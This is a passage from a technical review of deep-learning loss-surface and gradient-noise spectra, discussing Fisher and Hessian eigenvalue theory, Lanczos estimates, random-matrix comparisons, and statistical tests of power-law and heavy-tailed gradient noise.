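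Divide the Gram matrix of the output gradients by $n$ and call it $H_\ell$ for a network that ends at layer $\ell$. With weights $W$, activation slopes on the diagonal of $D$, and mean squared activity $a_\ell$, it obeys

$$H_{\ell+1} = a_\ell I + W D H_\ell D W^\top .$$

If the slopes are close to 1, the second term has nearly the same eigenvalues as $H_\ell$, and each layer adds $a_\ell$ to all of them. With activities scaled to a mean square of 1, most of the $n$ non-zero eigenvalues are close to the depth $L$. White noise would also produce a tight cluster, because parameters far outnumber output gradients, so the cluster alone is not enough to tell the network's spectrum from that of white noise.

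The spectrum is wider away from isometry. Hayase and Karakida solved the case of three weight layers exactly, for activation functions whose slope is either zero or a fixed non-zero value. If half the slopes are zero and all scale factors are 1, half of the non-zero eigenvalues equal 1. The others lie between 2 and 3 and cluster near both ends of that range. They follow the arcsine law of free probability instead of the Marchenko-Pastur law.

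The cluster of eigenvalues at $L$ implies a learning-rate limit of about $2/L$ for training on one example at a time. In experiments with 500 examples from Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, accuracy collapsed near this limit, although some very deep networks trained at higher rates after their spectra had changed substantially. The prediction for the largest eigenvalue fails when the Fisher matrix is averaged over many inputs.

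### Unlimited data and a fixed input dimension

Takeishi, Iida and Takeuchi (2021), in *Approximate Spectral Decomposition of Fisher Information Matrix for Simple ReLU Networks*, approximated the three clusters of Fisher eigenvalues for the output weights of a ReLU network with one very wide hidden layer. They assumed no biases, unlimited Gaussian data and a fixed input dimension $d$. The 2025 extension, *Neural Tangent Kernels and Fisher Information Matrices for Simple ReLU Networks*, takes the width to infinity and finds the function of the input $x$ that corresponds to each large eigenvalue.

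| Number of eigenvalues | Approximate value | Value for $d = 10$ | Functions of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(2d+1)/4\pi$ | 1.67 | Length $\lvert x\rvert$ |
| $d$ | $1/4$ | 0.25 | Coordinates $x_i$ |
| $d(d+1)/2 - 1$ | $1/(2\pi(d+2))$ | 0.013 | $x_i x_j/\lvert x\rvert$ and $(x_i^2 - x_j^2)/\lvert x\rvert$ |

(The 2021 paper has $1/(2\pi d)$ in the last row, which is almost the same for large $d$.) A simulation with $d = 10$, 10,000 hidden units and 100,000 examples shows the three groups clearly.

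For $d = 10$, these values give an effective dimension of about 7 for the 10,000 output weights. They imply that gradient descent learns linear functions about 19 times faster than the quadratic ones in the last group. According to the paper, the number of examples needed to estimate a component accurately is inversely proportional to its eigenvalue.

### Which assumptions change the answer

| Source | Examples | Activation mean | Inputs | Non-zero eigenvalues |
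|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karakida and colleagues | Any number | Non-zero, or with biases | Independent Gaussian | A few of order $n$, the rest much smaller |
| Fan and Wang | Proportional to width | Zero | Nearly perpendicular, may be structured | Bounded, from repeated Marchenko-Pastur maps |
| Hayase and Karakida | One | Zero in their experiments | One input of fixed length | Clustered near the depth |
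| Takeishi and colleagues | Unlimited | Non-zero | Independent Gaussian, fixed dimension | Groups of 1, $d$ and about $d^2/2$ |

The sharpest disagreement, over the largest eigenvalue, comes from the activation mean. When the activation function is odd and there are no biases, $\kappa_2$ is zero, and the formulas of Karakida and colleagues no longer separate the largest eigenvalue from the rest. Fan and Wang's assumptions exclude the shared component, so their largest eigenvalue stays bounded.

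If the number of examples is fixed, the remaining eigenvalues get closer together as the network widens, and a Marchenko-Pastur calculation adds almost no information. If the number of examples grows with the width, these eigenvalues form a continuous bulk whose shape depends on the data and on every layer.

Both sources of shared directions can be present in practice, because real data are structured and many real networks have activities with a non-zero mean. The CIFAR-10 result suggests treating these directions separately before comparing the remaining eigenvalues with a generalised Marchenko-Pastur law. Karakida and colleagues did not determine the shape of this bulk for deep networks with biases or a non-zero activation mean, and Fan and Wang's theorem does not cover such networks.

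## Measured Hessian and Fisher spectra of trained networks

The theorems above assume random weights, so researchers have to measure the spectra of trained networks. These measurements show a few large eigenvalues that reflect the classes in the data, and a bulk that does not follow the Marchenko-Pastur law. In small networks, however, the distances between neighbouring eigenvalues seem to match those of a standard random matrix.

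### Estimating a spectrum without forming the matrix

The image classifier VGG11 has 28 million parameters, so its Hessian has nearly $8 \times 10^{14}$ entries, too many to store. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector $v$ is much easier, because $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along $v$. Each product takes about as much computation as two gradients. The Lanczos algorithm (1950) estimates the spectrum from these products alone.

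The algorithm starts from a random unit vector $v_1$ and computes $Hv_1$. Removing the part of $Hv_1$ that lies along $v_1$, and rescaling the rest to unit length, gives $v_2$. Each later step multiplies the newest vector by $H$, removes the parts along the two newest vectors, and rescales. After $m$ steps, the numbers $v_j^\top H v_k$ form a small $m$-by-$m$ matrix whose only non-zero entries are on the diagonal and next to it. Let $\theta_j$ be the eigenvalues of this small matrix and $w_j$ the squared first entries of its eigenvectors. Then for a smooth function $f$,

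$$\sum_{j=1}^m w_j f(\theta_j) \approx v_1^\top f(H)\, v_1 ,$$

where $f(H)$ has the eigenvectors of $H$ and eigenvalues $f(\lambda)$. The two sides are equal if $f$ is a polynomial of degree at most $2m-1$. Over random starting vectors, the right-hand side averages to the mean of $f(\lambda)$ over the whole spectrum. The $m$ weighted points $\theta_j$ therefore stand in for millions of eigenvalues, and researchers usually replace each point with a narrow bell curve to draw a smooth density.

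The points converge quickly to isolated eigenvalues at the ends of the spectrum, but they do not resolve individual eigenvalues inside a dense bulk. They do give some information about gaps, because in exact arithmetic an interval with no eigenvalues contains at most one point.

Rounding errors gradually make the vectors $v_k$ less perpendicular to each other, which produces spurious copies of eigenvalues. Making each new vector perpendicular to all earlier ones prevents this, but requires storing them all. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, skipped this correction and kept only three vectors in memory. The resulting densities were still accurate in tests on synthetic matrices. Most of the spectra in that paper used 128 or 256 steps.

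### Class averages and the largest eigenvalues

Papyan trained VGG11 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each, and the Hessian had about ten outliers in each case. For the MNIST network, Papyan then subtracted one part of the Hessian at a time. Subtracting the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ removed the outliers, while subtracting the residual term $R$ shrank the bulk considerably. The outliers therefore come from $G$, which for this loss is also the Fisher matrix, and most of the bulk comes from $R$.

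Let $g_{i,b}$ be the gradient that example $i$ would have if its label were $b$, and let $p_{i,b}$ be the probability that the network gives to that label. Writing out the expectation in the definition of the Fisher matrix gives

$$G = \frac1N \sum_i \sum_b \delta_{i,b}\,\delta_{i,b}^\top, \qquad \delta_{i,b} = \sqrt{p_{i,b}}\; g_{i,b} .$$

In the 2019 paper, Papyan sorted the vectors $\delta_{i,b}$ into groups by the example's true class $a$ and the label $b$. Ten classes give a hundred groups. Let $\delta_{ab}$ be the average of one group, and let $\delta_a$ be the average of $\delta_{ab}$ over the $c-1$ wrong labels, where $c$ is the number of classes. If every class has the same number of examples, $G$ splits exactly into $G_0 + G_1 + G_2 + G_3$, with

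$$G_0 = \frac1c\sum_a \delta_{aa}\delta_{aa}^\top, \qquad G_1 = \frac{c-1}{c}\sum_a \delta_a\delta_a^\top, \qquad G_2 = \frac1c\sum_a\sum_{b\neq a}(\delta_{ab}-\delta_a)(\delta_{ab}-\delta_a)^\top .$$

$G_3$ is the scatter of individual examples around their group averages. $G_1$ has at most $c$ non-zero eigenvalues and $G_2$ at most $c(c-2)$, or 10 and 80 for ten classes. Papyan proposed that the top $c$ eigenvalues of $G$ are approximately those of $G_1$. The eigenvalues of $G_1$ can be computed from just the $c$-by-$c$ Gram matrix of the class averages.

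### An example with three classes

Papyan (2020) solves a simple case exactly, and the formulas can be applied to a small example. A linear classifier with ten-dimensional inputs and three classes has 30 weights. An input from class $a$ has the value 10 in coordinate $a$ and zero elsewhere, plus independent noise of variance 1 in every coordinate. For every input, the classifier assigns probability 0.9 to the correct class and 0.05 to each of the others.

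The gradient for label $b$ is the outer product of two vectors: the predicted probabilities minus the label (written as a 1 in position $b$ and zeros elsewhere), and the input. For class 1, the first vector is $(0.9, -0.95, 0.05)$ if the label is 2 and $(0.9, 0.05, -0.95)$ if it is 3. Their average is $(0.9, -0.45, -0.45)$, which determines $\delta_1$. Each differs from the average by 0.5 in two coordinates, and these differences determine $G_2$. With unlimited data, the 30 eigenvalues are:

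| Eigenvalues | From $G_0$ | From $G_1$ | From $G_2$ | From $G_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 outliers, one per class | 0.45 | 4.05 | 0 | 0.09 | 4.59 |
| 3 smaller outliers | 0 | 0 | 1.67 | 0.09 | 1.76 |
| 14 in the bulk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10 zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ten of the eigenvalues are zero because adding the same numbers to the weights of all three classes does not change the predicted probabilities. With finite data, sampling would spread out the 14 equal eigenvalues, but the outliers would remain far above them. If the class means were closer together, both groups of outliers would move towards the bulk.

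For any example, the hypothetical gradients weighted by their probabilities add up to zero, so the gradient for the correct label points in the opposite direction from the weighted average of the gradients for the wrong labels. In the example above, the correct label for class 1 gives $(-0.1, 0.05, 0.05)$, which is $-1/9$ times the wrong-label average, $(0.9, -0.45, -0.45)$. The average loss gradient of each class therefore lies along the same line as an outlier eigenvector of the Fisher, which matters for the directions in which training moves. This gradient is much shorter than the wrong-label average because the network already gives the correct label most of the probability, which is why $G_0$ contributes so little.

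### How well the class averages fit

Papyan tested the approximation on VGG11, ResNet18 and DenseNet40, with the same three datasets and 20 training set sizes from 10 to 5,000 examples per class. For each combination, Papyan tried 100 learning rates and kept the one with the lowest test error, which took 18,000 training runs. Plots for some of these networks show that the top ten eigenvalues of $G_1$ and of $G_1 + G_2$ were usually very close to each other, and slightly below those of $G$. They cannot exceed those of $G$, because adding a matrix with no negative eigenvalues never lowers an eigenvalue. The spiked model also predicts that the eigenvalues of $G$ will be larger. The paper gives no overall error figure, so the evidence for a close fit is visual.

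The class structure takes time to form. Papyan plotted the group averages $\delta_{ab}$ for ten ImageNet classes at several points in the training of ResNet50 and VGG16. The averages first clustered by the label $b$, then began to cluster by the true class $a$ at around epoch 18 in ResNet50 and epoch 10 in VGG16. They probably clustered by label at first because an untrained network responds similarly to all inputs, so its gradients depend mainly on the label.

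The eigenvalues from $G_2$ are hard to see on ordinary axes, so Papyan used 2,048 Lanczos steps to estimate the spectrum of the logarithm of $G$ for a VGG11 network trained on 136 CIFAR-10 images per class. The eigenvalues formed three separate groups. Subtracting the class averages removed the ten outliers, subtracting the differences between labels removed a second small group, and subtracting the scatter within groups removed the main bulk. More training moved the second group away from the bulk, and more examples made the two merge.

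The same class structure explains a flaw in K-FAC, a common approximation to the Fisher matrix. K-FAC averages a layer's input activities and its backward error signals separately over all examples, so it combines the activities of one class with the error signals of another. In an eight-layer network, Papyan found that the outliers of K-FAC did not line up with those of $G$. Averaging within each class before combining the activities and error signals made the outliers line up much better in the deeper layers.

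Papyan notes that the division into outliers and a bulk should disappear when there are more classes than units in a layer, even though the class averages still exist. In a language model, each token in the vocabulary is a class, and there are usually more of these than units in a layer, so the pattern found in image classifiers may not appear.

### The bulk does not follow a classical law

The bulk left after removing the outliers could still have been white noise. Granziol compared the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ of a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-100 with the Marchenko-Pastur law. The network has 15.3 million parameters, but the rank of $G$ is at most about 5 million, the product of 50,000 examples and 100 classes. If each pair of an example and a class counted as an independent sample, $q$ would be about 3. The law would then put two thirds of the eigenvalues at zero, none between zero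 and $0.56\sigma^2$, and the rest between $0.56\sigma^2$ and $7.6\sigma^2$.

The measured spectrum had no such gap. Apart from the outliers, most of the non-zero eigenvalues were close to zero, and the density fell rapidly away from zero. A very small $\sigma^2$ would close the gap, but it would also push the whole bulk to zero. Granziol cites a theorem that the distance between the spectrum of a finite $P \times P$ matrix and the Marchenko-Pastur limit shrinks at least as fast as $P^{-1/4}$. For ten million parameters, $P^{-1/4}$ is about 0.02, so the finite size of the matrix is not a plausible explanation for the missing gap either.

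Granziol did not test the generalised Marchenko-Pastur law, which also puts most of the bulk near zero if most directions have very little variance and a few have much more.

The residual matrix does not match its classical model either. Pennington and Bahri assumed that it follows the semicircle law, but Granziol found a sharp peak at zero with rapidly falling sides, and some outliers. In a VGG11 network, Papyan found a tail that the semicircle law lacks. The density of the residual eigenvalues fell roughly as a power law, with an exponent of $-2.7$ or $-2.2$ depending on how the spectrum was estimated.

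These misfits matter for theories that rely on the exact shape of a spectrum, such as Pennington and Bahri's formula for the number of negative eigenvalues at a critical point. They also matter for an influential argument by Anna Choromanska and colleagues, who modelled the loss as a spin glass, a physical system with random interactions. Choromanska and colleagues concluded that critical points form layers, with only minima at the lowest losses. Their proof requires the largest and smallest Hessian eigenvalues to stay extremely close to the edges of the semicircle. Granziol showed that a few outliers are enough to invalidate this step, even if the rest of the spectrum fits perfectly.

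Granziol proposed two other kinds of random matrix as replacements. One multiplies several independent random matrices, much as the chain rule multiplies the matrices of successive layers. Simulated products of five matrices had spectra with a peak at zero and a long tail, like the measured Gauss-Newton spectra. A formula for products also fitted the residual matrix well. However, that formula describes the complex eigenvalues of non-symmetric products. The residual matrix is symmetric and has only real eigenvalues, so the fit shows a similar shape but does not identify the mechanism.

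In the other kind, most entries of a random matrix are zero, which also produces a peak at zero and longer tails. To see whether real Hessians are sparse, Granziol sampled rows from the Hessian of VGG-16. About 84% of the entries were smaller than $10^{-6}$, but only 8% were smaller than $10^{-8}$, the limit of numerical precision. Most entries are small but not zero, and Granziol concluded that sparsity is relevant but does not explain the spectrum by itself.

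### Spacings between neighbouring eigenvalues

The eigenvalues of a matrix can have an unusual overall density and still resemble those of a random matrix at a finer scale, as did the energy levels of the heavy nuclei Wigner studied. Baskerville, Granziol and Keating (2021) looked for the same agreement in neural networks in *Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning*.

The usual reference is the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble: symmetric matrices whose entries are otherwise independent Gaussian numbers. Their eigenvalues repel each other, as the smallest case shows. A symmetric 2-by-2 matrix with diagonal entries $a$ and $d$ and off-diagonal entry $b$ has eigenvalues that differ by

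$$\sqrt{(a-d)^2 + 4b^2} .$$

This difference is close to zero only if $a-d$ and $b$ are both close to zero, which seldom happens by chance. For Gaussian entries, with the average spacing scaled to 1, the spacing $s$ has the density

$$\rho(s) = \frac{\pi s}{2}\, e^{-\pi s^2/4} ,$$

known as the Wigner surmise. It is also very accurate for large matrices. If the eigenvalues were independent, the density would be $e^{-s}$, and spacings near zero would be the most common. About 9.5% of independent eigenvalues have a spacing below a tenth of the average, compared with 0.8% under the Wigner surmise.

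Eigenvalues are closer together where their density is higher, so researchers must rescale them before comparing spacings. They replace each eigenvalue with the number of eigenvalues expected below it, which makes the average spacing 1 everywhere. Baskerville and colleagues estimated this number from two thirds of their matrices and measured the spacings in the remaining third. They also used the ratio of each spacing to the one before it, which needs no rescaling and works for a single matrix.

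Baskerville and colleagues measured the spacings between Hessian eigenvalues in networks small enough to compute every eigenvalue exactly, because Lanczos estimates do not resolve individual eigenvalues. They used linear classifiers and fully connected networks on MNIST, with 7,850 to 20,060 parameters. They also tested a small convolutional network, a linear classifier on the features of a larger pretrained network, and a regression network that predicts bicycle rentals. In all of them, the spacings closely matched the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble, although the eigenvalue densities did not look like a semicircle. The Gauss-Newton matrix of the bicycle network gave the same result.

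To get this match, Baskerville and colleagues had to discard the zero eigenvalues, which they did with a cut-off of $10^{-20}$. This cut-off is probably too low. Their largest network has ten units in its first hidden layer, each with 784 input weights, and most of the Hessians came from batches of 64 images. Such a batch spans at most 64 of the 784 input dimensions, so at least $720 \times 10 = 7{,}200$ directions in the weights have no effect on the loss. At least 36% of the eigenvalues must then be exactly zero, but in some batches only 29% fell below the cut-off. About a tenth of the eigenvalues kept in those batches must therefore have been rounding errors, which may also show random-matrix spacings.

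The Gauss-Newton test has the same weakness, because a network with one output and a batch of 64 gives at most 64 non-zero eigenvalues. Hessians computed over whole datasets have fewer zero eigenvalues, and their spacing ratios also matched, so the result does not depend on the batches alone.

Even a clean match in eigenvalue spacings would not show that a matrix follows the Marchenko-Pastur law, because most other large symmetric random matrices have the same spacings as Marchenko-Pastur matrices. Baskerville and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated Hessians that had widely different eigenvalue densities but indistinguishable spacing ratios. A match also gives no information about learning, since trained and untrained networks gave the same result. It is evidence against a Hessian made of many independent blocks, because their combined eigenvalues would have spacings close to those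 of independent numbers.

For larger networks, only indirect tests are possible. In *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory*, Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2022) treated the minibatch Hessian as a fixed matrix plus noise that shrinks as the batch grows. They assumed that the noise eigenvectors are spread evenly over all parameters, as in standard random matrices, and derived how the outliers should change with batch size. They then compared the formula with the top five outliers of three networks throughout training.

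Before training, the formula fitted the spectra of all three networks well. At the end of training, it still fitted a wide residual network well but not VGG16, and for a small fully connected network the fit broke down after one epoch. The formula has nine adjustable parameters at each point in training, so a good fit is weak evidence for the model. A poor fit is also hard to interpret, because any of the model's assumptions could be wrong.

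### A language model with 120 billion parameters

*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) applied the Lanczos method to a much larger model, OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight language model. It estimated the Hessian spectrum on Wikipedia text cut into 64-token sequences, using only ten Lanczos steps and without reorthogonalizing the vectors.

Ten steps give ten points per starting vector to represent 120 billion eigenvalues. That is too few to show whether the bulk has a Marchenko-Pastur shape, a power-law tail or a gap, or to count the outliers. The ends of the spectrum are more reliable. In exact arithmetic, the lowest point is never below the lowest eigenvalue, so the large negative values that Granziol and Juarev found imply eigenvalues at least as negative. They interpret these values as a sign that the model has not memorised the text,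 but they do not know what data OpenAI trained the model on, and they call the plot "only indicative".

Numerical error can also distort the measured spectrum. Granziol and Juarev estimated each product $Hv$ by moving the parameters a small distance $\varepsilon$ in both directions along $v$ and comparing the gradients. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the curvature changes over that distance, and if it is too small, rounding errors dominate. In Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, clear outliers appeared when $\varepsilon$ was between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$. At $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$ the outliers were no longer distinct and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix, so a poor choice of $\varepsilon$ can make a spectrum look like noise. For the 120-billion-parameter model they used $10^{-4}$, at the lower end of the range that worked for a model 750 times smaller.

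Granziol and Juarev ran more thorough checks on the smaller models. Using 30 times as much text hardly changed the spectrum of Pythia-160M, so sampling noise probably has little effect on its visible features. They also tested whether the layers of a language model have separate curvature, as many practical methods assume. In a 600-million-parameter Qwen model with 28 layers, they compared each layer's part of $Hv$ with the product of that layer's own Hessian block and its part of $v$, and found an average cosine of 0.31. If the contributions of different layers are roughly perpendicular, a layer's own block supplies only about 10% of the squared length of its part of $Hv$, and the other 27 layers supply about 3% each. The couplings between layers are then fairly weak individually, but together they outweigh the curvature within a layer.

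## Statistical tests of the gradient covariance spectrum

Xie and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the spectrum of the gradient noise, as opposed to curvature. Their formal tests on small image classifiers mostly did not reject a power law, even before training.

### Collecting and testing the gradients

Xie and colleagues built a data matrix in which each column is one minibatch gradient at fixed weights and each row corresponds to one parameter. They collected 5,000 gradients each for LeNet, a small convolutional network with 62,006 parameters in its CIFAR-10 version, and a fully connected network with 70 units per hidden layer. For the much larger ResNet18, memory limited them to 200 gradients, and they tested only the individual entries of the matrix, not its spectrum.

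For each spectrum they took the largest 1,000 eigenvalues and fitted a density proportional to $\lambda^{-\beta}$. The $k$-th largest eigenvalue then falls as $k^{-s}$ with $s = 1/(\beta-1)$, and the maximum-likelihood estimate of $s$ has a simple form:

$$\hat s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \ln\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_K}, \qquad K = 1000 .$$

Xie and colleagues fitted the power law using the average logarithm of the ratio between each eigenvalue and the smallest one in the test. They then used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest difference between the fraction of eigenvalues below a given value and the fraction that the fitted power law predicts. They rejected the power law if this difference, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, exceeded 0.043, the standard limit for 1,000 points at the 5% level.

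| Network and data | Weights | Distance (limit 0.043) | Exponent $\hat s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | Random | 0.022 | 1.43 |
| LeNet, MNIST | Trained | 0.021 | 1.30 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.021 | 1.30 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | Trained | 0.020 | 1.26 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Random | 0.0418 | 0.86 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Trained | 0.0415 | 0.87 |

The pattern held under most of the changes Xie and colleagues tried. LeNet still passed when they raised the batch size from 1 to 10,000, which shrank the eigenvalues roughly in proportion to $1/B$, as expected from a covariance of $C/B$. It also passed after training on MNIST with 40% or 80% of the labels flipped, or with completely random labels. Gradient clipping, weight decay, momentum and the depth of the fully connected network made little difference.

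Narrow fully connected networks failed the test. With ten units per hidden layer, the distance exceeded the limit both before and after training, and with 30 units it did so only before training. Adam failed more clearly, with a distance of 0.063. The columns in that test are Adam's outputs rather than raw gradients. Adam divides each coordinate by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients, which makes the parameters' variances more equal, so the result suggests that unequal variances between parameters account for much of the power law.

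A few of the top eigenvalues lay well above the straight line fitted on log-log axes. Xie and colleagues call them outliers, although they are compared with this line and not with the edge of a bulk. There were usually $c-1$ outliers for $c$ classes, and in some spectra the ninth eigenvalue was ten times the tenth. A LeNet with 100 outputs, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, still had nine outliers. The class averages that Papyan studied may explain this, because ten class averages minus their overall mean span at most nine dimensions, however many outputs the network has. Batch normalisation made the outliers less prominent.

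### Comparison with white noise

The plain Marchenko-Pastur law makes a definite prediction for these experiments. With 62,006 parameters and 5,000 gradients, $q$ is 12.4, so the largest and smallest non-zero eigenvalues should differ by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{\sqrt{12.4}+1}{\sqrt{12.4}-1}\right)^2 \approx 3.2 .$$

The tests used only the largest fifth of the non-zero eigenvalues. Under the Marchenko-Pastur law, the largest eigenvalue in that fifth would be about 1.3 times the smallest. Under a power law with exponent 1.3, the largest eigenvalue would be $1000^{1.3}$, or nearly 8,000, times the 1,000th. The power-law spectrum has an effective dimension of about 11, compared with 62,006 for white noise.

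White noise would also have failed the test. Applying the estimator to the top fifth of the Marchenko-Pastur curve gives an exponent of about 0.11 and a distance of about 0.13, three times the limit. The experiments include a case close to this control, in which the batch was the whole MNIST training set of 60,000 images. Every gradient should then have been the same, so the columns could differ only by rounding errors. Xie and colleagues list two spectra for this case, with exponents of 0.21 and 0.27 and distances of 0.11 and 0.20, and the test rejected both.

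So the LeNet gradients are not white noise, and no correction to the test could change that conclusion. The test is less reliable for determining whether the spectrum is exactly a power law.

### Weaknesses of the test

Xie and colleagues reverse the hypotheses of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. In their appendix, they take "not a power law" as the null hypothesis and accept the power law whenever the distance is small. In the standard test, the fitted distribution is the null hypothesis, and a small distance means only that the test does not reject it. A curve that bends slightly on log-log axes, such as a log-normal tail, might also pass. Xie and colleagues did not fit such alternatives or a generalised Marchenko-Pastur law.

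The limit of 0.043 is also too high. It applies to a distribution fixed in advance, but here the exponent was fitted to the same eigenvalues being tested. For a power law with a fitted exponent, the limit for 1,000 independent points is about 0.035. Every LeNet spectrum that passed has a distance of 0.031 or less, so it still passes, but the fully connected network in the table would fail both before and after training. The apparent effect of width is then also doubtful, because it rests on a change in distance from about 0.042 to 0.049, both above 0.035. Batch normalisation may contribute to the poor fit, since a four-layer fully connected network without it had a distance of only 0.015 and an exponent of 1.07.

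Neither limit is exact, because eigenvalues repel each other and so scatter less around their limiting curve than independent draws would. It is safer to use the distance to describe the fit. For LeNet, the fraction of tested eigenvalues below any given size is within about two or three percentage points of the power law's prediction.

A spectrum can pass the test even when its largest eigenvalues deviate strongly from the line. Nine outliers are only 0.9% of the points, so they can barely change the test distance. With an exponent of 1.3, however, the top nine eigenvalues hold about 60% of the total variance even when they lie exactly on the line.

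The networks in these spectral tests are also small, with tens of thousands of parameters. Xie and colleagues leave larger Transformers, the architecture of current language models, to future work.

### The dispute over heavy-tailed noise

The same gradient matrices help resolve an earlier dispute about whether gradient noise has infinite variance. The dispute began with *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban, 2019). Theories of training had usually treated the noise as Gaussian. Under small Gaussian noise, the time needed to escape a valley of the loss grows exponentially with the valley's depth. Infinite-variance noise causes occasional large jumps, so the escape time depends on the valley's width instead. This would help explain why training seems to end in wide valleys, which many researchers associate with good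 performance on new data.

Şimşekli and colleagues modelled the noise with stable distributions, whose tail index $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 2. A value of 2 is the Gaussian case, and any smaller value means infinite variance. The sum of $m$ independent copies of a symmetric stable variable $X$ has the same distribution as $m^{1/\alpha}X$. Grouping the data into sums $Y$ of $m$ values each therefore gives an estimate of $\alpha$:

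$$\frac{1}{\hat\alpha} = \frac{\text{average of } \ln|Y| - \text{average of } \ln|X|}{\ln m} .$$

They subtracted the full gradient from each minibatch gradient, pooled the results for all parameters and minibatches into one list, and applied the estimator to it. The estimates were far below 2, at 1.1 to 1.2 for fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 to 1.1 for convolutional networks large enough to perform well. Larger minibatches did not raise the estimates, although averaging more examples should make finite-variance noise more Gaussian.

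Pooling the parameters assumes that they all have the same noise distribution. Suppose instead that the noise on each parameter is Gaussian with its own variance $\sigma_j^2$, that the parameters are independent, and that each sum contains a typical mix of them. Then $Y$ is Gaussian with variance $m$ times the average $\sigma_j^2$, and the estimator gives

$$\frac{1}{\hat\alpha} = \frac12 + \frac{\ln(\text{average of } \sigma_j^2) - \text{average of } \ln \sigma_j^2}{2\ln m} .$$

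The numerator of the last term is zero if all the variances are equal and positive otherwise, so Gaussian noise with unequal variances gives an estimate below 2. With a million parameters and a hundred minibatches, $m$ is 10,000, and an estimate of 1.1 requires an average variance about 1,900 times the geometric mean. If the variances are log-normal, the parameters' standard deviations need only vary typically by a factor of seven in either direction. A larger batch divides every variance by the same number and leaves the numerator unchanged, so unequal variances also explain why batch size has no effect on the estimate.

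Correlation between parameters lowers the estimate too. If all the values in a sum were equal, $Y$ would be $mX$ and the estimate would be exactly 1. Panigrahi, Goyal and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, had already objected that the estimator needs independent, identically distributed coordinates and is reliable only if the data follow a stable distribution.

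Xie and colleagues tested the columns and rows of their matrix separately. A column shows how one gradient varies across parameters, and a row shows how one parameter's gradient varies across minibatches. The figures below give the percentage of columns or rows for which the test did not reject each distribution, using minibatches of 100 images.

| Network at random weights, CIFAR-10 | Variation | Power law not rejected | Gaussian not rejected |
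|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Across parameters | 81.8% | 0.3% |
| LeNet | Across minibatches | 0% | 66.8% |
| ResNet18 | Across parameters | 54.3% | 6.4% |
| ResNet18 | Across minibatches | 1.3% | 93.4% |

The heavy tails come mostly from differences between parameters. Minibatch sampling produces only the variation in each parameter's gradient across minibatches, and that noise looks much closer to Gaussian. On MNIST, the share of LeNet parameters that passed the Gaussian test rose from 13% with single examples to 76% with batches of 1,000, as the central limit theorem predicts when the variance is finite.

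The description of the Gaussian test wrongly states that a p-value above 0.05 rejects the Gaussian hypothesis and that smaller values mean a better fit. Under this rule, the table would support the opposite conclusion, since the average p-value for the random LeNet on CIFAR-10 was 0.34 across minibatches and 0.001 across parameters. The percentages follow the usual convention, in which a small p-value rejects the hypothesis, so only the wording seems to be wrong.

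Even with the correct rule, the noise is not fully Gaussian. About a third of LeNet's parameters failed the test, compared with the roughly 5% expected for truly Gaussian noise, even though each test used only 100 randomly chosen values, too few to detect small departures. The absence of power laws across minibatches does not rule out a stable distribution with $\alpha$ just below 2, which follows a power law only far out in its tail and could fail a test on the largest fifth of the values.

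Panigrahi and colleagues tested true minibatch noise in 2019, although Xie and colleagues describe their own later tests as the first formal ones. Panigrahi and colleagues drew 1,000 minibatches at fixed weights, projected each noise vector onto 1,000 random directions, and applied two standard tests for a Gaussian. In ResNet18, the noise looked Gaussian throughout training with batches of 4,096, only at the start with batches of 256, and never with batches of 32. The result for batches of 4,096 is hard to reconcile with infinite variance. If the noise for batches of 32 were stable with $\alpha$ below 2, the noise for batches of 4,096 would be an average of 128 such terms and would have the same tail index. However, random projections favour a Gaussian result because each one sums the noise from many parameters.

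*Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) also argues that gradient noise has finite variance. It relates how quickly averages of the noise become Gaussian to the noise's kurtosis, a measure of how much extreme values contribute.

The strongest evidence against Gaussian gradient noise comes from Battash and Lindenbaum (2023), in *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They measured each parameter of trained networks separately across minibatches, which avoids the pooling problem, and stable distributions still fitted better than Gaussians. For 150 parameters of a ResNet18 with batches of 400, the stable fit had half the average error of the Gaussian fit. For the language model BERT with batches of 8, it had a third of the error. A stable distribution with one $\alpha$ for all parameters fitted the ResNets slightly worse than a Gaussian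 did, which confirms that the parameters differ.

A stable distribution can fit gradient noise better than a Gaussian does without the noise having infinite variance. The stable family includes the Gaussian and has one more free parameter, so it would better fit any distribution with a sharp peak and moderately long tails, even if its variance were finite. Together, the evidence suggests that gradient noise is often non-Gaussian at ordinary batch sizes, with finite variance and very different scales for different network parameters.

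*Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports heavy-tailed noise in a small GPT-style model trained on web text, and still follows Şimşekli and colleagues in estimating the tail index. If this includes pooling the parameters, the estimate has the same bias. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a safer design, recording the length of the noise vector for each minibatch at fixed weights. Each minibatch then contributes a single number, so differences between parameters cannot be mistaken for differences between minibatches.

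Heavy tails in the weights can arise without heavy tails in the gradient noise. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) points out that each training step multiplies the distance from a minimum by a random factor that depends on the minibatch's Hessian. Repeated random multiplication generally produces power-law tails.

### Possible origins of the power law

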